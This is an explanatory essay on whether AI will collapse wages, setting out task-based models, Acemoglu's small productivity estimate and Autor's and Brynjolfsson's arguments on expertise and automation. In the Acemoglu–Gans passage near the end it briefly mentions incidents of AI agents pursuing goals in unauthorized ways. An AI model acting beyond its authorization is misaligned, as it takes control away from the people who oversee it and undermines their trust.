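# Why Leading Labor Economists Doubt That AI Will Collapse Wages Soon, and the Reply from Economists of Transformative AI

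## How AI can raise or lower wages

Economists have argued since the Industrial Revolution about whether machines make workers richer or poorer. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed the argument because software can now do writing, programming, analysis and customer service that employers used to need people for. Some economists think that AI could eventually do nearly all work, and that wages might then be very low. Several of the best-known labor economists doubt that this will happen soon. The two camps disagree partly about the technology and partly about how wages respond when machines take over some of the work. Both use the same model to study how wages respond.

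Among the doubters, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects AI to add little to output over ten years. David Autor, also at MIT, asks whose expertise AI will make more valuable and whose it will make less valuable. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, expects large effects and warns against building AI to imitate people. Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia professor on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Pascual Restrepo of Yale study transformative AI, which could do so much human work that it would fundamentally change growth and the role of labor. The camps overlap, since Restrepo developed much of the modern theory of automation with Acemoglu.

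### What counts as a wage collapse

A wage collapse is a large, lasting fall in most workers' real wages, meaning what their pay can buy. Job losses, slower wage growth and a smaller labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) can each happen without a wage collapse.

Fewer people might work because they no longer need to. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Bharat Chandar imagines a government that uses the gains from AI to pay everyone a million dollars a year. Many people would quit their jobs, but few would consider that a disaster. Conversely, if people must work to eat, they may all keep their jobs while their pay or hours shrink.

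Wage growth can also slow without wages falling. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) calculate in *Automation and New Tasks* that the total US private-sector wage bill per head of population grew by 2.5% a year from 1947 to 1987 and by only 1.33% a year from 1987 to 2017, with almost no growth after 2000. The slowdown was a serious disappointment for workers, but it was far from a collapse in wages.

Wages can rise even when the labor share falls, because the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share. Suppose each worker produces 100 and earns 60, a labor share of 60%. If AI raises output per worker to 150 and the labor share drops to 45%, the worker earns 67.5, or 12.5% more than before, while the amount going to owners of capital rises from 40 to 82.5. At that level of output, the wage would fall only if the labor share dropped below 40%. In *Economic Growth under Transformative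 AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish cases in which wages fall, rise more slowly than output, rise in line with it, or rise faster.

The US labor share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures that Autor and Kausik (2026) cite in *Resolving the automation paradox*, while the average real wage grew. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labor share is above that level, shifting work to capital raises wages, because output grows by enough to make up for labor's smaller share. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are all above it, and that the falling labor share accounts for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The estimate is less reliable than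 the theorem because it depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes with the unit used to measure capital. They also warn that wages should fall if the labor share falls because firms have gained market power.

### The task-based model

Economists used to model technology mainly as something that makes workers or machines more productive at everything they do. The task-based model instead starts from the separate tasks that go into making a product. A shirt, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's example, requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. Either labor or capital (which includes software) can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. In 2003, Autor and two co-authors became the first to use this approach systematically to study inequality, according to *Tasks at work*, a survey of the field by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025).

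Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, orders all tasks from 0 to N by people's advantage over machines, from smallest to largest. Capital does every task up to a threshold, I, and labor does the rest. Automation, the transfer of a task from workers to machines or software, raises I. New tasks, which are kinds of work that did not exist before and in which people have the advantage, raise N.

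A machine can completely replace a worker within a single task, but it is harder to replace one task with another, since no amount of extra weaving makes up for missing dye. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, scarce tasks limit output. Acemoglu sets σ at about 0.5, following an estimate by the economist Anders Humlum.

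Automation has two opposing effects on wages. Workers who did the automated task must compete for the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. Economists call this the displacement effect. Automation also makes the task cheaper, so firms produce more and need more of the human work that goes with that task. This productivity effect pushes wages up. Mediocre machines are therefore more likely to lower wages than excellent ones, because a machine barely cheaper than the worker displaces just as many people but raises productivity very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" and give automated customer service as an example.

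New tasks help workers by raising output and giving people more to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that without new tasks, two centuries of automation would have confined people to a shrinking set of old jobs. When American farms mechanized between about 1850 and 1870, labor's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17%. Meanwhile, production shifted toward industry, where new factory and clerical work helped lift the labor share from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

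Acemoglu and Restrepo find that displacement has outpaced new tasks in the US in recent decades. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labor by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%, while productivity growth also slowed. These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the change in each industry's labor share that the prices of labor and capital cannot explain, then count a fall as displacement and a rise as new tasks. They would therefore count a fall with some other cause, such as weaker unions, as automation, although they do compare their results with separate measures of automation and new tasks.

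Workers who lose tasks to automation fall behind other workers in pay. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and birthplace, between 1980 and 2016. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation had a 12% fall in its wage relative to other groups, and one that gained 10% more new tasks had a relative rise of 8.5%. These comparisons don't show whether pay fell in absolute terms for the groups that lost tasks, because the productivity effect raises pay in all groups and so doesn't appear in the differences between them.

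### The wage equation

Acemoglu's model gives the absolute change. After a small step of automation, the percentage change in the wage equals 1/σ times the gap between the percentage gain in output and the share of labor's tasks that machines have taken over:

Δw/w ≈ (1/σ) × (ΔY/Y − s)

Here w is the wage, Y is output with the number of workers held fixed, and s is the share of workers' tasks that AI takes over, weighted by the labor each task used.

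Suppose σ = 0.5, so that 1/σ is 2, and machines take over 5% of labor's tasks. If output rises by 1%, the wage changes by 2 × (1% − 5%), a fall of about 8%. If output rises by 5%, the two terms cancel and the wage does not change. If output rises by 7%, the wage rises by about 4%. The labor share falls in all three cases, so we cannot tell from a falling labor share alone whether wages are falling, unchanged or rising.

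A low σ magnifies the result because displaced workers crowd into tasks the economy cannot easily use more of, so the price of that work drops sharply. For the same reason, a rise in output makes those tasks scarce and raises their price.

Augmentation, the use of AI to make workers more productive in their existing tasks or able to do new ones, also raises wages less reliably in the model than one might expect. When workers get better at their existing tasks, they produce more, and the price of those tasks falls. If capital is fixed and receives 40% of income, roughly the current US figure, and σ is 0.5, making workers 10% more productive at everything they do raises their wage by only about 2%. If σ were below 0.4, the wage would fall. New tasks, by contrast, always raise wages in Acemoglu's model. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to calling every technology that works alongside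 people "augmenting".

### Why the supply of capital matters

Whether machines could take over 5% of labor's tasks while raising output by only 1% depends on how easily firms can get more machines.

In a competitive economy, all output goes to either workers or the owners of capital: Y = wL + RK, where L is the amount of labor, K the amount of capital and R the return on each unit of capital. Suppose firms can add as many machines as they like at an unchanged R. They automate a task only if doing so saves money. Machine owners earn no more per machine than before, so the saving must go to workers as firms compete to hire them, and the average wage must rise. In the wage equation, this means that firms keep adding machines until output has grown by more than the share of tasks that labor lost, so the 1% case cannot occur.

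In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) calculates how much the wage rises. Under these conditions, the wage changes of all groups, each weighted by the group's share of output, add up to the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined quantity of labor and capital used to make it. Suppose output is 100, labor receives 60, and machines take over 5% of labor's tasks at a 20% lower cost. Those tasks used to cost 3, so the saving is 0.6. That is 1% of labor's 60, so the average wage rises by 1%. With σ = 0.5, the wage equation implies that output grows by 5.5%. Labor receives 60.6 of the new total of 105.5, so its share falls to about 57% even though the average worker is slightly better off. Most of the extra output pays for the extra machines.

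The argument fails when capital is scarce. Firms that want to automate bid against one another for a limited stock of machines, which raises the rental rate of capital, R. The owners of capital can then collect more than the whole gain in output, in which case wages must fall.

Which assumption fits better depends partly on the time frame. Acemoglu notes that in standard growth models, people save and invest until R returns to its old level, so capital is plentiful in the long run. He also notes that under more general assumptions about saving, R tends to rise after automation, so wages could fall even in the long run. The stock of machines can grow only so much in a few years, which makes sudden automation more dangerous for wages than gradual automation that reaches the same level.

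Plentiful capital also protects only the average wage. Restrepo shows that a particular group's real wage can still fall if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost savings are small. A rising average does not rule out a wage collapse, which concerns most workers, because a well-paid minority can gain enough to lift the average while most workers lose. US wages have diverged more mildly. Restrepo cites an estimate that automation has raised the general level of US wages by 6% since 1980, a period in which the real wages of less-educated workers stagnated or fell.

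### What the skeptics are skeptical about

The two effects of automation help explain why "skeptic" is an imprecise term. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts opinion into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. Tawil quotes Korinek among the alarmed and places Acemoglu among the patient, who expect AI to change work gradually over several decades.

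Yet when The Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists about AI and work in June 2026, Acemoglu was one of five who expected AI to cause net job losses, according to Chandar, who was on the panel. The other four were Restrepo, Rebecca Henderson, Justin Wolfers and Chandar. Eight expected no change and two expected gains, though Chandar's tally covers only 15 of the 16. Autor also took part, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026), but was not among the five. All the respondents expected AI to raise productivity.

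Acemoglu's two positions are consistent. He estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and such a small productivity effect is bad for workers whose tasks machines take over. An economist who expects AI to be far more powerful may have more reason for hope about wages, at least while people still have tasks of their own to do.

The panel's answers are a poor guide to wages, however. The question set no time horizon, and Chandar answered with roughly 50 years in mind. He expects fewer people to work, mainly because AI will have made them rich enough to stop, but someone who expected mass unemployment would have given the same answer.

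A month later, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement that Brynjolfsson and Korinek had organized with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number was approaching 2,000 within days. The signatories say AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. They call for policies that steer AI toward complementing people, but make no forecast about wages.

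Axios attributes the statement's broad support to its being short and vague. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that it told policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine.

Acemoglu said he signed the statement, which Brynjolfsson organized, because the pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" and developers should aim at something else. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption, though he has called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless". Brynjolfsson has said that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzle him.

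## Acemoglu's case that the effects will be small

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers to get his ceiling of 0.66% for the ten-year gain in TFP. He set out the calculation in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated in 2024 and appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025. Critics can replace any of the numbers and see how much the ceiling changes.

### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication relies on a result the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If one activity in a competitive economy becomes slightly cheaper, TFP for the whole economy rises by the percentage cost saving times that activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and software makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

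When bookkeeping gets cheaper, firms will buy more of it and some bookkeepers will move to other work. The theorem can leave out these adjustments when the saving is small, because firms have already divided their workers and machines among different uses so that moving a few of them would hardly change total output. The theorem is therefore an approximation that gets worse as the change gets bigger. It also does not cover products that do not exist yet.

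For AI, the formula is:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in the tasks AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

The formula works the same way whether AI takes over a task or helps a worker do it faster, because only the saving counts.

### How Acemoglu reaches 0.66%

Acemoglu bases his estimate of the share of work that AI could affect on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). In that paper, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and the language model GPT-4 judge whether such a model could cut the time each task takes by at least half. Acemoglu weights the tasks by pay and finds that about 20% are exposed to AI.

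Firms will not use AI everywhere it could help, because installing it costs money. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, found that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of the tasks that computer vision, or software that interprets images, could do, weighted by wages. Acemoglu applies that percentage to all tasks exposed to AI, which are 20% of the economy's tasks. He concludes that firms could profitably automate 20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy's tasks.

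Acemoglu estimates the saving in each task by averaging the results of two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time for writing assignments by 40%, and Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a 14% productivity gain among customer-service agents. The average, 27%, is a saving on labor only. Tasks also use offices, computers and other capital, and labor accounts for 53.5% of costs in the exposed tasks, so the overall saving is 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%.

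Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. In an April 2024 draft, Acemoglu had put the limit at 0.71%, which the formula gives with a labor share of 57%.

Spread over ten years, 0.66% is about 0.07 percentage points a year. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, so an effect this small would be very hard to find in the national statistics.

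### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the writing and customer-service experiments involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy-to-learn task, success is simple to recognize and depends on few circumstances. One of his examples is telling someone how to boil an egg. In a hard-to-learn task, the right action depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. His example is diagnosing a persistent cough and recommending a treatment. The cough could have many causes, some of them rare, and the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was right.

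When a task has no clear measure of success, AI has to learn by imitating the people who do it now. Acemoglu infers that AI will do these hard tasks about as well as those people and save much less than it does in easy tasks. Allowing for hard tasks reduces the TFP gain to 0.53%. The formula gives that result if, for example, 27% of the affected tasks are hard and AI saves a quarter as much in them as in the easy ones.

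### What the estimate implies for wages

Acemoglu calculates that the average wage will rise by about 1.0% over the ten years, or 0.8% after allowing for hard tasks. He expects GDP to rise by between 1.4% and 1.56%, more than TFP, because firms also invest in extra equipment. Capital's share of income rises by 0.31 percentage points in his calculations.

The wage figure can be checked from the TFP gain. If the return on capital is unchanged, the average wage rises by the TFP gain divided by the labor share. With a labor share of two-thirds, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises the average wage by 1.0%, and a gain of 0.53% raises it by 0.8%. With a share of 60%, closer to the recent US level, the wage increases are 1.1% and 0.9%.

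Acemoglu assumes that the return on capital does not change, which rules out a fall in the average wage, so the forecast of a small rise is not independent evidence that wages are safe. Suppose instead that the stock of capital could not grow and that machines completely took over the 4.6% of tasks. With σ at 0.5, the wage equation would give 2 × (0.66% − 4.6%), a fall of about 8%. This exaggerates the danger, since scarce machines would become expensive and firms would automate less. Yet even an 8% fall would leave human labor far from worthless. The main protection for workers in Acemoglu's forecast is the small share of tasks that AI affects.

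Capital's share also rises by much less than the roughly three points in the earlier example, where machines took over 5% of labor's tasks. Acemoglu's figures fit a future in which workers keep most of the affected tasks and use AI to do them faster.

The average includes some losses, since Acemoglu predicts that wages will fall slightly for some groups of women with little education. He expects AI to increase inequality less than earlier automation did, because its effects are more evenly spread across the workforce, but he finds no evidence that it will reduce pay inequality. AI that makes low-paid workers more productive can even increase inequality if it gives them no new tasks, because the price of what they produce falls.

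These figures leave out new tasks and any scientific discoveries that AI makes possible, both of which could raise wages. Acemoglu told MIT that nobody knows yet where the new tasks will come from. He also warns that some of them, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, may do harm but would still add to measured GDP.

### Which input matters most

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations. The last column of the table below shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes when only one input changes to Aghion and Bunel's value.

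| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap in proportional terms, more than any other factor. No single change is enough to produce a large effect, but the changes multiply. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula and reports an even wider range of results.

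Acemoglu's exposure figure looks low for a ten-year forecast. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks, and that this share would rise to between 47% and 56% with other software built around the model. Using that range would raise Acemoglu's TFP gain to between 1.6% and 1.9%. Much of this software now exists. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), mentions coding assistants and search tools.

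The 23% is weaker still, because it comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. Svanberg and colleagues illustrate their method with a small bakery that could install a camera system to spot spoiled ingredients. Its five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time on such checks, so the system could save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. Language models have this problem to a lesser degree, because the developer trains a model once and sells access to millions of users. A bakery can start using one for emails right away. Svanberg and colleagues say that automation would spread faster if AI became cheaper or if vendors sold it as a service. Their 23% also reflects costs at the time of the study, while Acemoglu applies it to a ten-year period.

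The 23% is therefore a weak basis for forecasting the effects of language models. But Acemoglu's conclusion does not depend on it alone. Even if every exposed task were profitable to automate, the TFP gain would be only 2.9%.

The 27% saving comes from experiments with early AI assistants, in which a person still did the job. If AI instead did the whole task for a tenth of what the worker cost, the labor saving would be 90%, and Acemoglu's other inputs would give a TFP gain of 2.2%. Using Aghion and Bunel's figures for exposure and profitability too would raise the gain to about 14%, although Hulten's theorem is less reliable for changes that large.

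A larger TFP gain raises the average wage only if firms can get enough capital. With an unchanged return on capital and a labor share of 60%, Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% TFP gain would raise the average wage by about 11%. But their inputs also imply that AI affects 30% of tasks. If machines took over all of those tasks while the stock of capital stayed fixed, the average wage would fall by about 46% according to the wage equation. This case is extreme, and the equation is accurate only for small changes, but it shows that the inputs that make AI more productive also make a wage collapse easier to imagine.

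### Diagnosis as a test of the hard-task argument

AI now appears able to diagnose better than the people it learned from. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, that compared Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

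These results count against Acemoglu's inference that AI will perform hard tasks about as well as people do. They do not fully test the argument, because the researchers could score the AI against a known answer in each simulated case, while a doctor treating a real cough often has no such answer. A real patient may also describe the symptoms badly or fail to take the medicine. Greater accuracy may not save money either, since a hospital that adds AI and keeps all its doctors may provide better care without spending less on labor.

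The result also has a limited effect on the TFP estimate. If Acemoglu dropped the distinction between easy and hard tasks, the gain would only rise from 0.53% back to 0.66%. The study would change the forecast much more if it meant that AI could do many tasks outside the 20% that Acemoglu counts as exposed, or do them without a doctor.

Acemoglu's general answer to results like this one is that AI's achievements in programming and radiology are impressive but confined to laboratory settings, where the context is clear. He made this argument in a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He still expected AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work completely within ten years.

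His example is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95% accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers almost no benefit for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems. The example shows that a technology can work well and still spread slowly, but not that AI will do so. Carollo and colleagues found that AI use was growing rapidly, though many firms used it little or not at all. They concluded that AI had so far had a small effect on national productivity and that the recent rise in productivity growth came mainly from older causes. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover systems released since then.

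### What Acemoglu said in 2026

Acemoglu has not raised his estimate after two years of progress in AI. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. Acemoglu said that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and he doubted that it was near.

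The formula supports the first half of that statement. If AI saved 27% of labor costs on every task in the economy and every firm adopted it, TFP would rise by 14.4% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year. That would be a historic improvement, but growth of 10% a year or more would require AI that could do most work by itself at low cost. Many economists of transformative AI could accept this reasoning and still disagree with Acemoglu about how soon such AI will arrive.

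Acemoglu's reasons for doubting that it is near are weaker. According to Lichtenberg, he argues that current models perform badly on many aspects of real work, such as making unexpected connections between fields. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, and they link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That solution is hard to reconcile with a general inability to make unexpected connections. It fits better with Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks, because a proof is either valid or not, which gives AI the clear measure of success he thinks it needs.

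Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson call AI's capacity to automate work "substantial" in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Acemoglu argues that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. People can learn from a few examples, by trial and error and from one another, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data. In *Do we need to redirect AI* (2026), a presentation for the World Bank, he concludes that the two are more likely to be complements than substitutes. The difference alone does not establish this, since calculators work nothing like human clerks and still replaced clerks who did sums.

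In October 2026, Acemoglu posted questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them and collected the posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). Acemoglu wrote that current models had impressive capabilities but that AI companies might be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. He had in mind recent incidents in which AI agents pursued their goals in unauthorized ways. In an article that Gans quotes, Acemoglu suspects that today's AI is a "brittle house of cards", more likely to fail as people demand more of it. If so, firms would have to keep people checking its work, and the savings in hard tasks would stay small.

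Gans replied that an AI system can be both superintelligent and distorted. A system that breaks rules to reach its goal may be very good at reaching it, so misbehavior is not evidence of weak abilities. This is a sound objection to Acemoglu's diagnosis, but it weakens his economic forecast less, since a firm may be just as reluctant to rely on a capable system that breaks rules as on one that makes mistakes. Gans also objected that confining AI to safe uses, as Acemoglu proposed, would stifle experimentation. He expects people to learn to manage AI's distortions as they have learned to manage one another's.

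Slow adoption is a better argument for modest effects than the claim that AI is weak, and some economists who think highly of the technology accept it. Moll and Imas expect long delays before new capabilities raise GDP, and they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. But their baseline growth rate of 4% to 5% a year is one to two percentage points above the average US rate since 1947, while Acemoglu's GDP estimate amounts to an extra 0.15 points a year.

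## Autor and Brynjolfsson on whether AI supports or replaces workers

Acemoglu's wage forecast depends heavily on AI affecting only a small share of tasks. Autor's and Brynjolfsson's arguments could hold even if AI affects most jobs. They ask whether AI will make people's abilities more valuable or give employers a cheap substitute for them. Both think the answer depends partly on how people choose to build and use AI.

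### Autor on scarce expertise

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) defines expertise as the competence a task requires. Expertise earns a premium when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Most controllers could work as crossing guards, while a guard would need years of training to direct aircraft.

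Computers changed which expertise was scarce. Typists, bookkeepers and machine operators had earned a middle-class living by following rules accurately, until computers did it far more cheaply. Computers were bad at work that depends on judgment, because people often cannot state the rules they follow, so nobody could write those rules into a program. Doctors, lawyers and managers kept making the decisions but got the information they needed faster, and their pay rose steeply. Many people who would once have become clerks or machine operators went into cleaning, food service or security, where the extra competition held down wages that were already low.

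AI learns from examples, so it can pick up some of the judgment that nobody could program. Autor argues that it could therefore undo part of what computers did by helping people with less training make decisions that only elite professionals make now. He compares this to the rise of nurse practitioners, registered nurses with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicine. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary in 2022 was $125,900.

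AI did not cause that growth. A group of nurses and doctors created the occupation in the 1960s because primary care doctors were in short supply. They had to set up training and certification and get the rules on medical practice changed despite opposition from the American Medical Association. Electronic records later helped nurse practitioners make better decisions. The example shows that more people can take on expert decisions and earn good pay for it, but the required master's degree keeps nurse practitioners fairly scarce. Software that let anyone diagnose patients would not protect pay in the same way.

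Autor also expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs, unless immigration rises sharply, because birth rates have fallen and everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 is already alive. But a shortage of people supports wages only if employers still need people, so his argument depends on his view that AI will mostly be a tool for trained workers, and on his doubts in 2024 that robots would soon cope with unpredictable surroundings.

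Autor calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". He thinks the real risk is that expertise will lose its value. People would still have jobs but could offer only generic labor, and most of the wealth would go to the owners of AI. If that happened to most workers, wages could collapse without mass unemployment.

### What the experiments with novices measured

Autor supports his claim with experiments in which AI helped the least skilled workers most. Acemoglu's productivity estimate uses a 27% labor saving drawn from two of them. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, a random half of the professionals could use ChatGPT, and the weakest writers in that half did about as well as the median writer without it. In the customer-service study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, new agents with AI took three months to reach a level of performance that took new agents without it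 ten months.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI tool that was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them, yet their diagnoses did not improve. The radiologists often overruled the AI when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain and their own judgment was better. Autor concludes that doctors need training to use AI well, but a hospital manager might conclude that the AI should read those scans alone.

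The results Autor reports measure speed and quality, not pay. If a beginner with AI can match an experienced worker, employers have less reason to pay extra for experience. The period in which workers and AI do better together than alone may also be brief. In chess and Go, teams of people and computers beat either one alone for a time, until human help no longer improved the computers' play. Autor and Thompson (2026) suggest in *Beyond Job Displacement* that customer service may be following the same pattern.

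### Automating the simple or the expert part of a job

Autor and Neil Thompson, also at MIT, developed the argument into a formal model in *Expertise* (2025). They assume that each worker in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines do not, and that people can do any task up to their level of expertise but none above it. If software takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify for the job and their competition lowers its pay. If software takes over the simple tasks, the job consists mostly of work that few people can do, so its pay rises but fewer people can get it.

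Accounting clerks are an example of the second outcome. Software took over much of their filing and basic arithmetic and left them to resolve problems such as accounts that did not match. Between 1980 and 2018, their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell by 32%, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million.

For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the harder work of tracking stock and calculating prices, leaving counting and shelving. Their hourly pay fell 13%, from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose 175%, from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Computers could do many of the tasks in both occupations, so a count of exposed tasks like the one behind Acemoglu's estimate could not have predicted that their pay would move in opposite directions.

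Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialized the words in its description were. Where an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%. Employment tended to fall in these occupations, as the model predicts.

Employment may also have fallen because customers want only a limited amount of bookkeeping, so faster clerks leave less work for others. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that demand grows enough to prevent this, but they accept that this explanation is plausible.

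The model also predicts an occupation's pay only relative to the economy-wide average, so it can show who gains and who loses but not whether wages as a whole rise or fall. For most workers to lose, AI would probably have to take over the expert part of many occupations faster than new kinds of expertise appeared. Something like this happened to British weavers in the early 19th century. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, their earnings fell by two-thirds as mills replaced them with children and unmarried women who needed little training.

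Autor and Thompson expect AI to have opposite effects on pay even within programming. Senior engineers can hand over routine code and spend more time on design, so their pay will probably rise. Junior engineers are paid to write that code, so Autor and Thompson's model predicts lower entry-level wages and possibly more jobs, as people with less technical skill enter the field. In medicine, doctors' pay may fall if AI can diagnose, while nurse practitioners could earn more if the law lets them take on that work.

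A job can survive even when AI does one of its central tasks very well. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that radiologists are now in short supply, partly because the population is aging and partly because they do much more than read scans. Such a job is protected only while its other tasks need a person and are hard to separate from the one that AI does.

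Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050, and they take seriously a future in which human labor is no longer scarce and most people have nothing to sell.

### Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) warns against making human imitation the goal of AI. The title refers to the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. An employer who can buy a machine that does what a worker does has little reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs. If the machine instead lets the worker do something new, the employer still needs the worker, who can demand a share of the gains.

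Brynjolfsson's argument is also about ownership. Much of what a skilled worker knows exists only in the worker's head, and an employer cannot buy it outright or resell it. Once software contains the same knowledge, its owner can copy it and control who uses it. A fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth with everyone, but people whose work nobody needed would have little power to demand a share. They would be in the trap, dependent on the owners of the technology and unable to improve their position.

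He also argues that imitation produces less value. In his thought experiment, the mythical inventor Daedalus builds machines that do all the work of ancient Greece, such as herding sheep, making pots, and burning incense for the sick. The Greeks could live in leisure, but they would still have no modern medicine, because the machines would only do existing work more cheaply. Most of the economic value created since then has come from new goods and services.

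The thought experiment is a good argument for new products but a weaker one for keeping people involved in producing them, because the machines in it don't invent anything. If AI could imitate both inventors and potters, automation might also produce new medicines, and workers could still lose their bargaining power.

Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and governments have too much incentive to automate. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people already doing a task shows that it is possible and useful. Managers find it simpler to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign a business, and labor is usually their biggest cost. Governments tax labor more heavily than equipment. Employers also don't bear all the harm to a community when its members lose their jobs.

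He illustrates the tax problem with two firms that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The firm with employees generates more tax because it pays payroll tax and its workers pay tax on their wages. But it also generates more income, since it pays those wages and still makes the same profit, so the comparison is little help in judging what the owners would prefer.

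The difference in tax rates is a better argument. Suppose a worker and a machine could each do a job for $100 before tax, and taxes add 25% to the cost of labor and 5% to the cost of equipment. The firm would pay $125 for the worker and $105 for the machine. It would still choose the machine if the machine's pre-tax price were $119, even though the worker could do the job with fewer resources. Taxes like these encourage "so-so" automation, which displaces workers and adds little to output.

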